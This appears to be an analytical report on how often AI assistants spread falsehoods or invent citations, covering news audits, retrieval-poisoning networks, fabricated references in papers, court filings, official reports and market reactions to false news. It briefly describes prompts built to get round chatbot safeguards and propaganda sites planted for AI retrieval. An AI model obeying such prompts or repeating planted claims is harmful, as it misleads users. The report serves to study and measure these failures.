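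Two features of the audit could have raised its rates. Every question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which may have led assistants to credit a broadcaster with things it had not reported. When Radio France asked about Elon Musk in this way, Gemini drew on a satirical radio segment and linked to a Telegraph video that contained none of the information. The broadcasters also have an interest in the result, since they compete with assistants for audiences and want regulators to act. The review process could have lowered the rates, because project teams rechecked the significant issues that journalists had flagged, which would remove false alarms but find few of the errors the journalists had missed.

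The audit does not seem to have been repeated in 2026, although the EBU had said it wanted to continue on a rolling basis. In July 2026 the EBU was still relying on the 2025 figures, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Those figures are for assistants running on models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which their makers have since replaced.

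### NewsGuard's monitor

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, has tested chatbots more often, but with questions meant to make them err. It sells related services and offers AI companies fuller versions of its audits, so it benefits if the problem looks serious.

The test uses three prompts for each of ten false claims (Euronews, 2025). One false claim from 2026 was that Ukraine had damaged a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. A neutral prompt could be "Did Ukraine damage the monastery?" and a leading prompt could be "Why did Ukraine damage the monastery?" A malicious prompt is designed to get around the chatbot's safeguards, for instance by requesting a news article that presents the claim as fact. Ten chatbots therefore give 300 answers, 100 of them to malicious prompts.

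The best-known result is from NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), which found that chatbots repeated false claims in 18% of answers in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025. NewsGuard named the products for 2025, and The Decoder gives their rates as 57% for Inflection, 47% for Perplexity, 40% for both ChatGPT and Meta, 37% for both Copilot and Mistral, 17% for Gemini and 10% for Claude. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that Gemini's rate rose from 7% to 17% over the year, but each chatbot answered only 30 prompts, so the rise amounts to three more false answers.

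The small number of claims is a bigger weakness than the small number of prompts. A single claim that every chatbot gets wrong adds ten percentage points to the average. In 2025, NewsGuard's "fail rate", which counts both false answers and refusals, was 40% in June, 25% in July and 35% in August. The chatbots are very unlikely to have improved and then worsened that much in three months, so most of the change probably came from the choice of claims. The choice of claims also affects comparisons between one August and the next.

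The January 2026 edition of NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that 11 chatbots, including ChatGPT-5.2, repeated false claims in more than 28% of answers. That rate is lower than in August 2025 but higher than the 20% in NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), so it doesn't establish a trend in either direction. NewsGuard tested the same 11 chatbots on ten claims in May 2026, but its public summary gives no overall rate.

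### Refusing and answering

Refusals fell from 31% to 0% between the two Augusts, while false answers rose. NewsGuard links both changes to web search, which let chatbots answer many questions about current events that they used to decline because their training data ended too early. Some of these answers came from unreliable pages.

The remaining answers were debunks, in which the chatbot corrected the false claim, and their share must have risen from 51% to 65%. The chatbots therefore improved by NewsGuard's own fail rate, which fell from 49% to 35%, even though their rate of false answers nearly doubled in the same year. Among the questions the chatbots answered, the share answered falsely rose from 26% (18 out of 69) to 35%.

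Whether users were better off depends on how much harm a false answer does. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a refusal earns 0, and a false answer loses k points. The average score per 100 prompts was then 51 − 18k in 2024 and 65 − 35k in 2025. The 2025 chatbots score higher only if k is below about 0.82, which means a false answer must do less harm than a correct one does good. That may be true for a question about a football result, but it is unlikely to be true for a question about a medicine.

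This calculation counts every refusal as a missed chance to inform someone. For the malicious prompts, refusing to write the fake article seems a good response, even though NewsGuard counts it as a failure.

Web search may also explain less of the change than NewsGuard suggests. Perplexity was built around web search from the start, yet it debunked every false claim it was given in August 2024 and repeated nearly half of the claims it was given a year later. Harder claims, a new model or a different way of choosing sources could each have contributed.

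In the EBU and BBC audit, assistants also rarely refused to answer ordinary questions. They declined 17 of 3,113 (0.5%), compared with 3% in the BBC's first round. One BBC journalist complained that Gemini gave an explanation when the accurate answer was that nobody knew.

Developers can also restrict what an assistant reads. The chatbot of ChatEurope (2026), a joint project of European news organisations, answers only from a database of its partners' articles and links to them. It received almost 89,700 messages between July 2025 and October 2026. The team reports that this approach works when the articles contain the answer, but that many people want advice on their personal situation, which news articles can't give. The team first used the fastest model available, but switched to a slower one after finding that the first left out details from the articles.

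### Chatbots, search summaries and search links

Chatbots did better in a mid-July 2026 test that NewsGuard helped to design. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, by the American public broadcaster NPR, covers 15 false narratives that Russia, China or Iran had spread since December 2025. For each narrative, the researchers wrote one neutral and one leading question but no malicious prompt. They put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access, and to four search engines.

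An answer counted as a debunk only if it challenged the falsehood at the start, analysed it accurately somewhere and reached the right conclusion. On average, the six chatbots' answers met this standard about three-quarters of the time. All six rejected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery.

NPR calls this result surprisingly good, but NewsGuard's July 2025 edition also had a debunk rate of 75%. The two tests used different claims, and NPR's had no malicious prompts, so the matching rates don't mean that chatbots stayed the same for a year. They do suggest that much of the contrast between alarming and reassuring headlines comes from what people expected.

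The search engines' AI summaries did worse than the chatbots, though as a group they debunked most of the narratives. Google's AI Overviews debunked most of those they addressed, Bing's failed on most, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Google showed a summary for 27 of the 30 questions, while Bing's result is based on fewer than 15 summaries.

NPR also compared chatbots and AI summaries with ordinary search links, this time counting an answer as a failure only if it did not challenge the falsehood at all. A page of links failed if every relevant result on it repeated the falsehood uncritically. This test was lenient on search engines, because one good link anywhere on the first page was enough to pass, even if a user would have clicked on a different one. Chatbots still failed less often than the links, while the summaries failed more often.

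A chatbot can also leave an important caveat until late in its answer. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the story to the magazine Le Point. Le Point never published it, and the source was a fake video imitating the magazine. Meta AI didn't mention until its sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation. NPR did not count such answers as debunks.

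Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that asking a chatbot to look at the evidence again usually improves its answer. But Yazan and colleagues found no clear benefit from further messages when the chatbot's first answer was wrong.

NPR judged only the gist of each answer, so an AI Overview can pass its test and still contain unsupported claims. Xu and colleagues found that 11.0% of claims in AI Overviews were unsupported. According to NPR, only a small fraction of these involved fabrication, and the rest lacked citations.

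### Content planted for retrieval

Some falsehoods reach assistants because people publish them for machines to find. A network of websites posts the same false story many times, often under names that resemble those of real newspapers. Few people may visit these sites. Reliable outlets have usually written nothing about an event that never happened, so a search for it returns mostly the network's pages. The assistant then finds several sources that agree only because they copied the same story.

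In June 2024, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on stories from a network of 167 websites that posed as local news outlets and served Russian interests. Axios' *Leading chatbots are spreading Russian propaganda* (2024) reports that the chatbots repeated false narratives in 32% of answers to 57 prompts, often citing the fake sites as reliable. One story was about a nonexistent Ukrainian "troll factory". A year later, NewsGuard tested chatbots on claims from the Pravda network, a set of pro-Kremlin sites that it believes were designed to influence AI models. *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) reports that the chatbots repeated the claims or gave no answer 24% of the time.

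These audits show that planted stories can end up in chatbots' answers. They are weaker evidence that the planting caused the errors, because nobody tested the same chatbots on the same claims with the network's pages removed. A chatbot may also accept a false premise because the user stated it. In NPR's test, Claude cited state-aligned sources more often when it failed to debunk a claim. Those sources may have misled it, or it may have used them because it found little else.

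Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, found in a working paper that AI tools give more inaccurate information when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. He and other researchers also found that fact-checking articles may greatly improve a model's answers once they are in its training data. Publishing a correction may therefore help machines as well as readers, but only after the false story has already been circulating.

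AI answers in NPR's test cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as ordinary search results did. On that measure, networks gained no special access by targeting chatbots. But NPR tested only in English, and it cites research in *Nature* which found that models gave more favourable answers about China's government when asked in Chinese. The research found the same pattern for other countries with little media freedom.

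Some tests measure only whether an assistant will pass on propaganda when asked for it. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom organisation, asked chatbots in French for news from Russian outlets that the European Union has sanctioned. ChatGPT, Grok and Claude supplied summaries and links, while Meta AI consistently refused. Playtech's *ChatGPT, Grok și Claude au distribuit știri din presa rusă sancționată* points out that the test documents a weakness but can't show how often such material appears in ordinary conversations.

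Falsehoods also spread without anyone planting them. In NewsGuard's June 2025 audit, the false claim that chatbots repeated most was that a Chinese military plane had secretly flown into Iran during Iran's war with Israel. A claim like this, which relied on data from a flight-tracking website, can look well sourced, and during a war there may be no reliable correction for days.

### From audit rates to everyday use

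Google told NPR that the questions in its test were "rare" and not representative of normal use. This objection has some merit, because an overall error rate depends on how often people ask each kind of question. Suppose an assistant gives wrong answers to 25% of questions about planted falsehoods and 3% of all others. Its overall error rate is about 3.2% if 1% of its users' questions are about planted falsehoods, and 5.2% if 10% are. No published audit appears to have measured what share of users' questions are about planted falsehoods.

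Questions about doubtful stories may be more common than Google implies. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, 10% of people used chatbots for news each week, and 33% named checking the reliability of news sources as a use, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*. People who have just seen a suspicious story are likely to ask the kind of question that NewsGuard and NPR tested.

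An audit's failure rate can depend even more on how it defines failure than on which questions it asks. In a study covered by Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions on news topics. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, but 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. The 90% figure is a poor measure of how many false statements a reviewer would have to catch.

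Auditors may also use a different version of the product from the one most people have. Google objected to another test, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, because the test used outdated Gemini models, reached through a channel for developers. Google said its public website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them, but by then Full Fact had told it which claims to check. Microsoft's summaries have also changed, and the failed queries that NPR shared with the company no longer produce a summary.

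An audit can also test assistants under easier conditions than normal. Many of the broadcasters in the EBU and BBC audit usually block AI assistants from their sites but lifted the blocks for the test. In ordinary use, assistants may not have access to those articles. *Revealed*, an analysis by the British think tank IPPR, found that the BBC was entirely missing from the news answers of ChatGPT and Gemini.

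In a later Full Fact study that comes closer to everyday use, researchers asked Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026, including whether voters in Britain need identification. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the study, says the chatbots were usually right and resisted well-established misinformation. Most of the errors it describes were outdated or miscalculated figures. On 15 September, DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Several chatbots gave a weekly allowance for asylum seekers of £8.86, which the government had replaced with £9.95 in June 2025.

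Gemini made a subtler mistake when asked how many migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026. It took the total up to 1 August (14,526), subtracted July's arrivals (2,316) and answered 12,210. The subtraction was correct, but the result included people who arrived on 1 August. A reviewer who looked for 12,210 in the official statistics would not have found it, and one who repeated the subtraction would have got the same wrong answer.

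Repeating the questions also exposed errors that a single test could miss. Several chatbots correctly said on some days that England last won a major football trophy in 2025, but wrongly said 2022 on others. Ten weeks of daily questions produced thousands of answers, but they cover only 22 topics, so the study is better evidence of how answers vary from day to day than of how often assistants are wrong overall.

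## What human review let through: audits of published papers and case reports

Audits of AI assistants count errors before anyone has checked the answers. Papers, court filings and official reports should have had at least one check, if only by their own authors, so a fabricated reference in one of them means that somebody missed it or never looked. Fabricated references are the easiest of these errors to count because researchers can look up millions of references.

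### The audit of 111 million references

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined about 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology), SSRN (social sciences, law and the humanities) and PubMed Central (PMC), which holds articles from biomedical journals. The first three are archives of preprints, which are papers that authors post without waiting for peer review. From PMC, the team used a random 10% of papers from 2020 to 2025.

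The team searched for the title of each reference in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two large catalogues of research, and found 95.1% of the references. Checks by hand showed that most of the wrongly unmatched references either were to non-academic sources, such as news articles, or had titles that the software had extracted badly. A language model removed the non-academic sources, which left 2.33% unmatched, and a second attempt at extracting the titles reduced this to 1.54%. The team then looked up the remaining references in Google Scholar. They counted a reference as valid if they found a clear match or if several papers cited a work with the same title.

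Some of the references that still matched nothing were real works missing from every database, or contained the kinds of mistakes authors made long before chatbots existed. The unmatched share was fairly stable until late 2022 and then rose sharply, so Zhao and colleagues used the period before 2023 as a baseline and counted only the excess as fabricated. For instance, if 1% of an archive's references had matched nothing in 2022 and 1.3% matched nothing in 2025, the estimate for 2025 would be 0.3%. The method can't identify which references make up that 0.3%. It also assumes that ordinary errors stayed as common as before, although the team reports similar results from several alternative tests.

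| Archive | Papers | References | Estimated share fabricated, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 1,465,145 | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 261,928 | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 421,698 | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PMC (10% sample) | 374,807 | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |

SSRN's rate is about one reference in 52, compared with one in 370 for PMC. The August numbers add up to 12,738, and nearly two thirds of that total comes from PMC, where Zhao and colleagues examined only one paper in ten. The PMC sample averages under 300,000 references a month, and 0.27% of that is about 800, so the 8,140 for PMC must be an estimate for the full archive. They estimate 146,932 fabricated references for the whole of 2025, assuming that the trends up to August continued until December.

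Zhao and colleagues consider their total conservative because they counted only invented titles and tolerated spelling and formatting errors. The total also excludes any real paper cited for claims it doesn't contain. The Google Scholar step could also miss some fabricated references, because one that several authors had copied would count as valid. The team found a growing number of works that appear in Google Scholar only because other papers cite them. A reviewer who searches for the title and finds such an entry could easily conclude that the work exists.

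### What moderators and journals stopped

arXiv's moderators screen submissions with some help from software. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that moderators had rejected. By August 2025, about 2.2% of the references in rejected manuscripts were fabricated, 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. But moderators reject only some submissions, and the team estimates that 78.8% of fabricated references passed moderation and appeared on the site.

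The other 21.2% is better evidence of what arXiv's whole screening process keeps out than of how well its moderators spot fabricated references. arXiv doesn't design its moderation to check reference lists, and when a manuscript fails screening for another reason, any fabricated references in it are kept out too.

To measure what journals catch, the team traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions in PMC. The published versions still contained 85.3% of the fabricated references, though authors, reviewers, editors and copy-editors had all had a chance to remove them.

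That comparison may be slightly unfair to journals, because it covers only papers that a journal eventually published. It leaves out any preprint that an editor rejected over its references and no other journal took. Some unmatched references may also be real works missing from the databases, which nobody would have had a reason to delete. The 78.8% and the 85.3% come from different archives, so multiplying them doesn't give the share of fabricated references that would survive both stages.

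Fabricated references are easy to miss partly because they are spread thinly across papers. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to 10% of references matched nothing rose by 3.6 percentage points over the period, while the share in which at least half matched nothing rose by 0.1 points. If one of a paper's 40 references is fabricated, a reviewer who looks up five at random has a 12.5% chance of picking it, and would have to look up 36 for a 90% chance.

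A reviewer may also recognise an author's name in a fabricated reference and not think to look up the title. Many of the invented works have invented authors, but when the names did match real researchers, those researchers had published 68.8% more papers than the researchers named in comparable real references.

Having more reviewers or a more prestigious venue doesn't reliably solve the problem. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) examines 100 fabricated references in 53 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. Three to five experts had reviewed each paper. The data come from GPTZero, a detection software company that scanned 4,841 accepted papers. Its staff confirmed each case after the software flagged it. About 1% of the accepted papers had a fabricated reference, but nobody counted how many such papers the reviewers rejected, so the share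 that got past review is unknown. Among the PMC journals, Zhao and colleagues found the lowest rate in the top tenth by scientific impact and the highest in the bottom tenth, but no steady trend between them.

### The Lancet audit and its much lower rate

Maxim Topaz, a health AI researcher at Columbia University, became interested in the problem after missing a fabricated reference himself. He told 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that he had used a chatbot to polish a commentary and had checked every reference because he knew that chatbots invent them. A journal editor then questioned a reference that he had missed, and it turned out to be a fake that the chatbot had inserted.

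His team then audited 2,471,758 openly available papers from PMC, dated from January 2023 to 18 February 2026, and reported the results in *Fabricated citations*, a letter to The Lancet (Topaz, Roguin and Gupta, 2026). The papers contained 125.6 million references, but the team checked only the 97.1 million with a PubMed identifier, the number that the biomedical index PubMed gives to each article. A program fetched the record for each identifier and compared its title and other details with the reference. Filters then removed mismatches caused by formatting problems or informally shortened titles, and the program searched four databases for the remaining references. A reference counted as an error if the program found the work under another identifier, and as fabricated if it found nothing.

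This process found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. About one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference in 2023, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Three people independently reviewed 500 of the entries without knowing the program's verdict, and their review put its precision at 91%. At that rate, roughly 3,700 of the 4,046 would be truly fabricated and about 360 would be false alarms, or one in 270,000 of the 97.1 million references. Topaz told 林 that keeping false alarms this rare was the hardest technical problem.

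*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) compares the two audits, whose totals look hard to reconcile. They differ partly because the Lancet total includes 2023, when fabricated references were rare. A fairer comparison uses the last quarter of 2025, for which Topaz and colleagues found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. At an average of 39 checked references per paper, that is about 0.013% of references. Zhao and colleagues estimated 0.27% for PMC a few months earlier, about 20 times as much.

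The Lancet audit checked only references with a PubMed identifier, which probably explains most of the remaining difference. A work that doesn't exist has no identifier of its own, so a fabricated reference could enter the audit only if it carried another work's identifier. Most fabricated references probably carry none, and the audit excluded such references without checking them. Topaz and colleagues describe the excluded 23% as mainly websites, books and other material that PubMed doesn't index. That description could be accurate even if the excluded group contained most of the fabricated references, because they would be a tiny part of its nearly 29 million references.

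The Lancet figure is therefore a count of fairly certain cases, and the true number must be higher. Topaz and colleagues measured how many of their flags were right but not how many fabricated references the program missed. Zhao and colleagues cover far more kinds of reference but can only estimate a total. Their 0.27% is probably the better guide to how often a biomedical paper cites a work that doesn't exist, while the Lancet audit is more useful to an editor who needs to know which papers to correct.

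According to 林, 98.4% of the affected papers had not been corrected or retracted. Topaz and colleagues recommend that publishers check references automatically before peer review.

*Fake references are not only a medical problem* (Business News This Week, 2026) reports that the same group later examined 500,000 papers in science, engineering and computing. This time they kept only references with a DOI, so similar limits apply. About one paper in 1,600 had a fabricated reference in 2023, and one in 435 did in the first quarter of 2026. Most of the 619 affected papers had one or two, but 27 papers had five or more and accounted for over a third of the fabricated references. An editor could deal with those 27 quickly, but most of the affected papers would still need a check.

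The group also found fabricated references in 37.2 of every 10,000 preprints on medRxiv, a medical archive, compared with 16.4 of every 10,000 peer-reviewed articles. Peer review may explain only part of this difference, because the two groups of papers may also have had different authors and subjects. When Zhao and colleagues followed the same papers from preprint to journal, they found that peer review had a much smaller effect.

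### What the audits cannot prove about cause

Both audits examined only published work, so neither can prove that AI produced a particular reference. Topaz and colleagues list deliberate misconduct and paper mills (businesses that sell fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts) as other possible sources. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) gives an example from the audit that resembles a paper mill. The same two people were core co-authors of 11 papers in one surgical journal in 2025, with 15 fabricated references on subjects as varied as gene-editing diagnostics and gut microbes. A paper mill can also use a chatbot, so these explanations overlap.

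The timing fits AI use only loosely. Both audits found the steepest rise from about mid-2024. Topaz and colleagues attribute the delay to publication, since papers take roughly 100–200 days to appear after submission. But ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so that lag would put the first affected papers in 2023. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the rise instead followed the arrival of AI search and research assistants that produce citations automatically. Neither team tested its explanation, and the Lancet letter also mentions changes in which journals PubMed indexed.

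Zhao and colleagues have more direct evidence. They estimated AI use from the wording of arXiv abstracts and found more fabricated references in fields with more AI use (a correlation of 0.44) and in papers with stronger signs of AI writing. The fabricated references may not have come from the AI, though, since an author in a hurry might use a chatbot for the prose and carelessly copy references from somewhere else. The correlation also doesn't show whether anyone included them deliberately.

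Even so, AI is probably the main cause. Language models readily invent well-formatted references that name real researchers as authors, and no other known source of such references grew so quickly at that time. The audits provide weaker evidence about why people failed to catch these references. Papers with fabricated references tended to have less experienced last authors and smaller teams. On arXiv, their last authors had published 62.1% fewer papers before 2023 than those on comparable papers. These authors may have known too little of the literature to recognise a fake, had fewer co-authors to check their work, or used AI more.

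These audits also can't tell whether the data in a paper are real, which requires other tests.

### Court filings

Courts offer better evidence on who failed to check, because judges often make lawyers explain themselves. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, collects court decisions in a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It includes decisions in which the court found or implied that a party had relied on AI-invented material, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed. Most involve fabricated citations. The database held 2,334 decisions on 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

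This is a count of decisions, not of fabricated citations or punished lawyers. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the database in October and found 1,492 cases from the United States. In 885 of them the person responsible had no lawyer, and 587 involved a lawyer. Only 116 of the lawyers' cases were marked as involving a professional sanction. The lawyers' cases still matter most as evidence about review, because lawyers have a duty to check what they file and usually have access to the databases they need. These cases rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

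The worldwide numbers seem to have fallen during 2026. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He attributes the drop mainly to better AI models and tools, and told Robert that he doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered.

The fall is plausible but uncertain, partly because cases reach the database late. Its total grew by 150 between 10 October and 23 November, but it held only 117 fourth-quarter cases, so at least 33 of the additions were from earlier quarters. The third-quarter figure may still rise. The count would also fall if errors became harder to notice, because it includes only those that were caught. Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026) reports that a separate Canadian database recorded 104 decisions in 2025 and 146 by late September 2026. That doesn't contradict Charlotin, because a year's total can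 exceed the previous year's even if quarterly numbers are falling.

No one knows how many filings contain fabricated citations that neither the judge nor the other side looked up. Charlotin's count is therefore a minimum, and calculating an error rate from it would require knowing how many filings used AI.

Individual cases show how a check can fail even when someone carries it out. In *Mata v. Avianca*, two lawyers and their firm were responsible for checking a brief that cited at least six nonexistent decisions. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the citations, the two lawyers submitted what they claimed were copies of the decisions, but ChatGPT had written those too. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, mainly for standing by the fake decisions after the court had questioned them.

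A lawyer in Louisiana made a similar mistake three years later. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes how a law clerk caught fabricated quotations in the lawyer's first draft. The lawyer asked Claude, which had made the errors, to correct them and filed the result without reading it. Judge Jerry Edwards Jr. then found seven quotations that were misrepresented or didn't appear in the decisions cited. He fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course.

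Checks also fail when each person relies on somebody else. In a £90 million English lawsuit involving Qatar National Bank, a solicitor cited 18 cases that did not exist. The Independent's *UK judge warns of risk to justice* reports that the client had done the research with public AI tools and the solicitor had trusted it. Judges noticed and referred him to his professional regulator. In a later English High Court case, a senior prosecutor cited a ruling that did not exist. UA.News' *CPS prosecutor cited a non-existent precedent in the High Court* reports that it probably came from an AI summary in a web search. Her employer, the Crown Prosecution Service, already required human review of AI output. The false citation didn't change the result, but two judges found her explanation unsatisfactory.

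Some lawyers don't seem to have checked at all. In November 2026, the European Court of Human Rights barred a Romanian lawyer from representing applicants for two years. While examining her submissions, the judges found nonexistent cases, invented paragraphs in real judgments, and real judgments that contradicted her argument. UA.News' *The ECHR has barred a Romanian lawyer from representing applicants* reports that the court held that a quick search of its free case database would have exposed many of the errors. That search would have caught the nonexistent cases, but somebody would have had to read the real judgments to find the invented paragraphs and the contradictions.

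Judges' offices have made the same mistake. A federal court in Mississippi issued an order containing a nonexistent appeal decision, made-up passages of legislation and statements from people who did not exist. A law clerk had used an AI tool, and the court said the draft should never have gone on the record. In October 2026, an appeals court cancelled a later injunction and had the case reassigned to another judge, according to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026). Checking before release is more important for a court order than for a lawyer's filing, because the order takes effect immediately, whereas an opponent and a judge normally examine the filing first.

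### Government and consultancy reports

Official reports rarely have an opponent with a reason to look up every footnote. In three well-documented cases, outsiders found the errors after publication.

The Australian government paid Deloitte, a consultancy, about A$440,000 to review a computer system that penalises people on welfare. Deloitte should have checked its report before delivering it, and the employment department should have checked it before publishing it in July 2025. Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report credited a colleague with a book she had never written. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. A corrected version in October disclosed the use of a language model, and Deloitte repaid the last instalment of its fee. The department said the recommendations were unaffected.

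South Africa's communications department published a draft national AI policy in April 2026, after the cabinet had approved it for public comment. The news site News24 then found that at least six of the draft's 67 academic references did not exist, which both the department and the cabinet had missed. Some of the journals cited were real, but their editors confirmed that they had never published the articles. Solly Malatsi, the minister responsible, withdrew the whole draft within weeks. He said the most plausible explanation was that somebody had included AI-generated references without verifying them.

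Faulty footnotes have also appeared in cyber threat reports from ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. Researchers at the Westphalian University of Applied Sciences in Germany tried the links in one report and found 26 of its 492 footnotes faulty, according to Der Spiegel. ENISA acknowledged shortcomings and said it had used AI for minor editing. At that error rate, about 5%, checking 50 random links before publication would have had a better than 90% chance of finding at least one bad one.

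The three cases show that approval by a client, a department or a cabinet doesn't mean anybody opened the sources. The consequences also didn't depend much on the number of errors. South Africa withdrew a policy over six known fabrications, while Deloitte's client kept the recommendations of a report with more known problems.

### False news and market prices

Financial markets can react to a false report in seconds, whereas a court or a department can correct a document after a few weeks. In three cases from before and after the arrival of chatbots, people and programs acted on information before anyone had checked it.

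On 8 September 2008, shares in the parent company of United Airlines fell from about $12.30 to about $3 within minutes because a genuine but old newspaper article about the company's December 2002 bankruptcy filing was mistaken for news. The article was in a Florida newspaper's online archive without a clear date. An automatic list of popular stories linked to it, and Google's software found the link and treated the article as new. An employee of an investment research firm then found the article in a search and sent a summary to users of Bloomberg's financial terminals.

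Programs had brought back the old article and given it the wrong date, but a person turned it into a news alert. The employee, the firm and Bloomberg's readers could all have checked with the airline. Published accounts don't establish how much of the fall came from traders selling by hand and how much from automatic orders.

Nasdaq stopped trading in the shares, and the company denied the story. When trading resumed, the price recovered to $10.92, still 11.2% below the previous day's close. *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock* (Carvalho, Klagge and Moench, 2011) compared the later prices with a model's predictions. The price didn't return to the predicted level until the seventh trading day, although the story was publicly known to be false from the first. The paper tested several explanations and found support for none.

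In the second case, on 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP), a major news agency, and falsely posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The Dow Jones index fell by about 1% in roughly two minutes, and the companies in the S&P 500 briefly lost about $136 billion in value. AP's staff and the White House denied the report within minutes, and prices recovered almost as quickly.

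People wrote and corrected the false message, but programs probably did much of the selling in between. Trading firms already used software that scanned the news for words such as "explosion", and prices fell faster than most people could have read the message, checked it and placed an order. Other programs don't read the news but respond to falling prices by selling or withdrawing their offers to buy. The speed alone doesn't show which kind of program started the fall. A person might not have decided better, because the message came from the agency's real account.

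People played a larger part in the third case. On the morning of 7 April 2025, with shares falling because of new American tariffs, accounts on X posted that Kevin Hassett, a White House adviser, had said the president was considering a 90-day pause. Hassett had been asked about a pause on television that morning but had not said this. CNBC, a business news channel, repeated the headline on air, and the Reuters news agency then published it, citing CNBC. The S&P 500, which had been down as much as 4.7% that day, rose to a 3.4% gain. The White House called the report fake news, and most of the gain disappeared.

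Journalists at CNBC and Reuters should have looked for the original interview, which anyone could watch. A trader who saw the claim on X, on CNBC and from Reuters might have taken it for three confirmations, but the CNBC and Reuters reports both traced back to X. Automated trading probably made the jump faster and larger, since many firms' programs read headlines from the major agencies. No public breakdown separates the programs' purchases from those of people who read the same headlines.

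Two days later, the president did announce a 90-day pause for most countries, and the S&P 500 closed above its peak from the false report, so investors who had bought at that peak and kept their shares had a gain. The headline was still false when it appeared, because Hassett had not made the statement, and the later announcement does not justify how journalists checked it.

An exchange can limit the damage by halting trading, as Nasdaq did in 2008. A halt stops further sales at a mistaken price and gives people time to call the company. American exchanges have since added automatic pauses for individual stocks, triggered when the price moves too far from its average over the previous five minutes. A stock that fell like United's would now normally be paused much sooner.

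The market-wide rules are less useful against false news. They stop trading only when the S&P 500 falls at least 7% from the previous day's close. The fall in 2013 was far too small to trigger them, and the false headline in 2025 made prices rise. Lower limits would stop trading after more false reports, but also after more true ones, because prices alone don't show whether a report is true.

A halt also does not cancel earlier trades. Nasdaq refused to cancel the United trades, so people who had sold at $3 kept their losses. Exchanges can cancel some clearly erroneous trades, but that rule is mainly for mistakes in the order or the trading system, such as a mistyped price. Someone who sells at the market price because of a false report still intended to place that order.

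## Benchmark tests of automatic claim and citation checkers

The lawyers, consultants and officials who published false citations had often not opened the sources. An automatic checker can open every source, but it also makes mistakes. Researchers use benchmarks to measure how often it does. These are sets of claims or references whose correct verdicts are already known.

### From passage to verdict

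An assistant might write, "The Merrow bridge opened in 1934. It carries 14,000 vehicles a day, more than any other bridge in the county." A standard checker first uses a language model to split the passage into claims and replace "it" with "the Merrow bridge", so that each claim makes sense alone. It then retrieves evidence for each claim from the cited source or a new search. A model compares each claim with the evidence and chooses one of three verdicts.

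| Claim | Evidence retrieved | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The Merrow bridge opened in 1934 | A county history gives 1931 | Contradicted |
| The Merrow bridge carries 14,000 vehicles a day | The county survey gives 14,000 | Supported |
| The Merrow bridge carries more vehicles than any other bridge in the county | The survey counted traffic on this bridge only | Not settled |

Finally, the checker combines the verdicts into a score. One supported claim out of three gives 33%, or 50% if the checker leaves out the unsettled claim. If the checker requires support for every claim, the whole passage fails. Two studies can therefore publish very different figures from identical verdicts.

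Splitting a sentence into separate claims can also hide an error. A checker might turn "the bridge closed because of the flood" into "the bridge closed" and "there was a flood". A source could support both claims even if the bridge closed for repairs.

Small error rates add up over a document. If a checker judges 95% of claims correctly and its errors are independent, its chance of judging all 20 claims in a document correctly is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. For a 95% chance, it would need to judge about 99.7% of claims correctly. If its errors cluster in a few difficult documents, it will check more documents without error but make several errors in each difficult one.

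### How well checkers judge support

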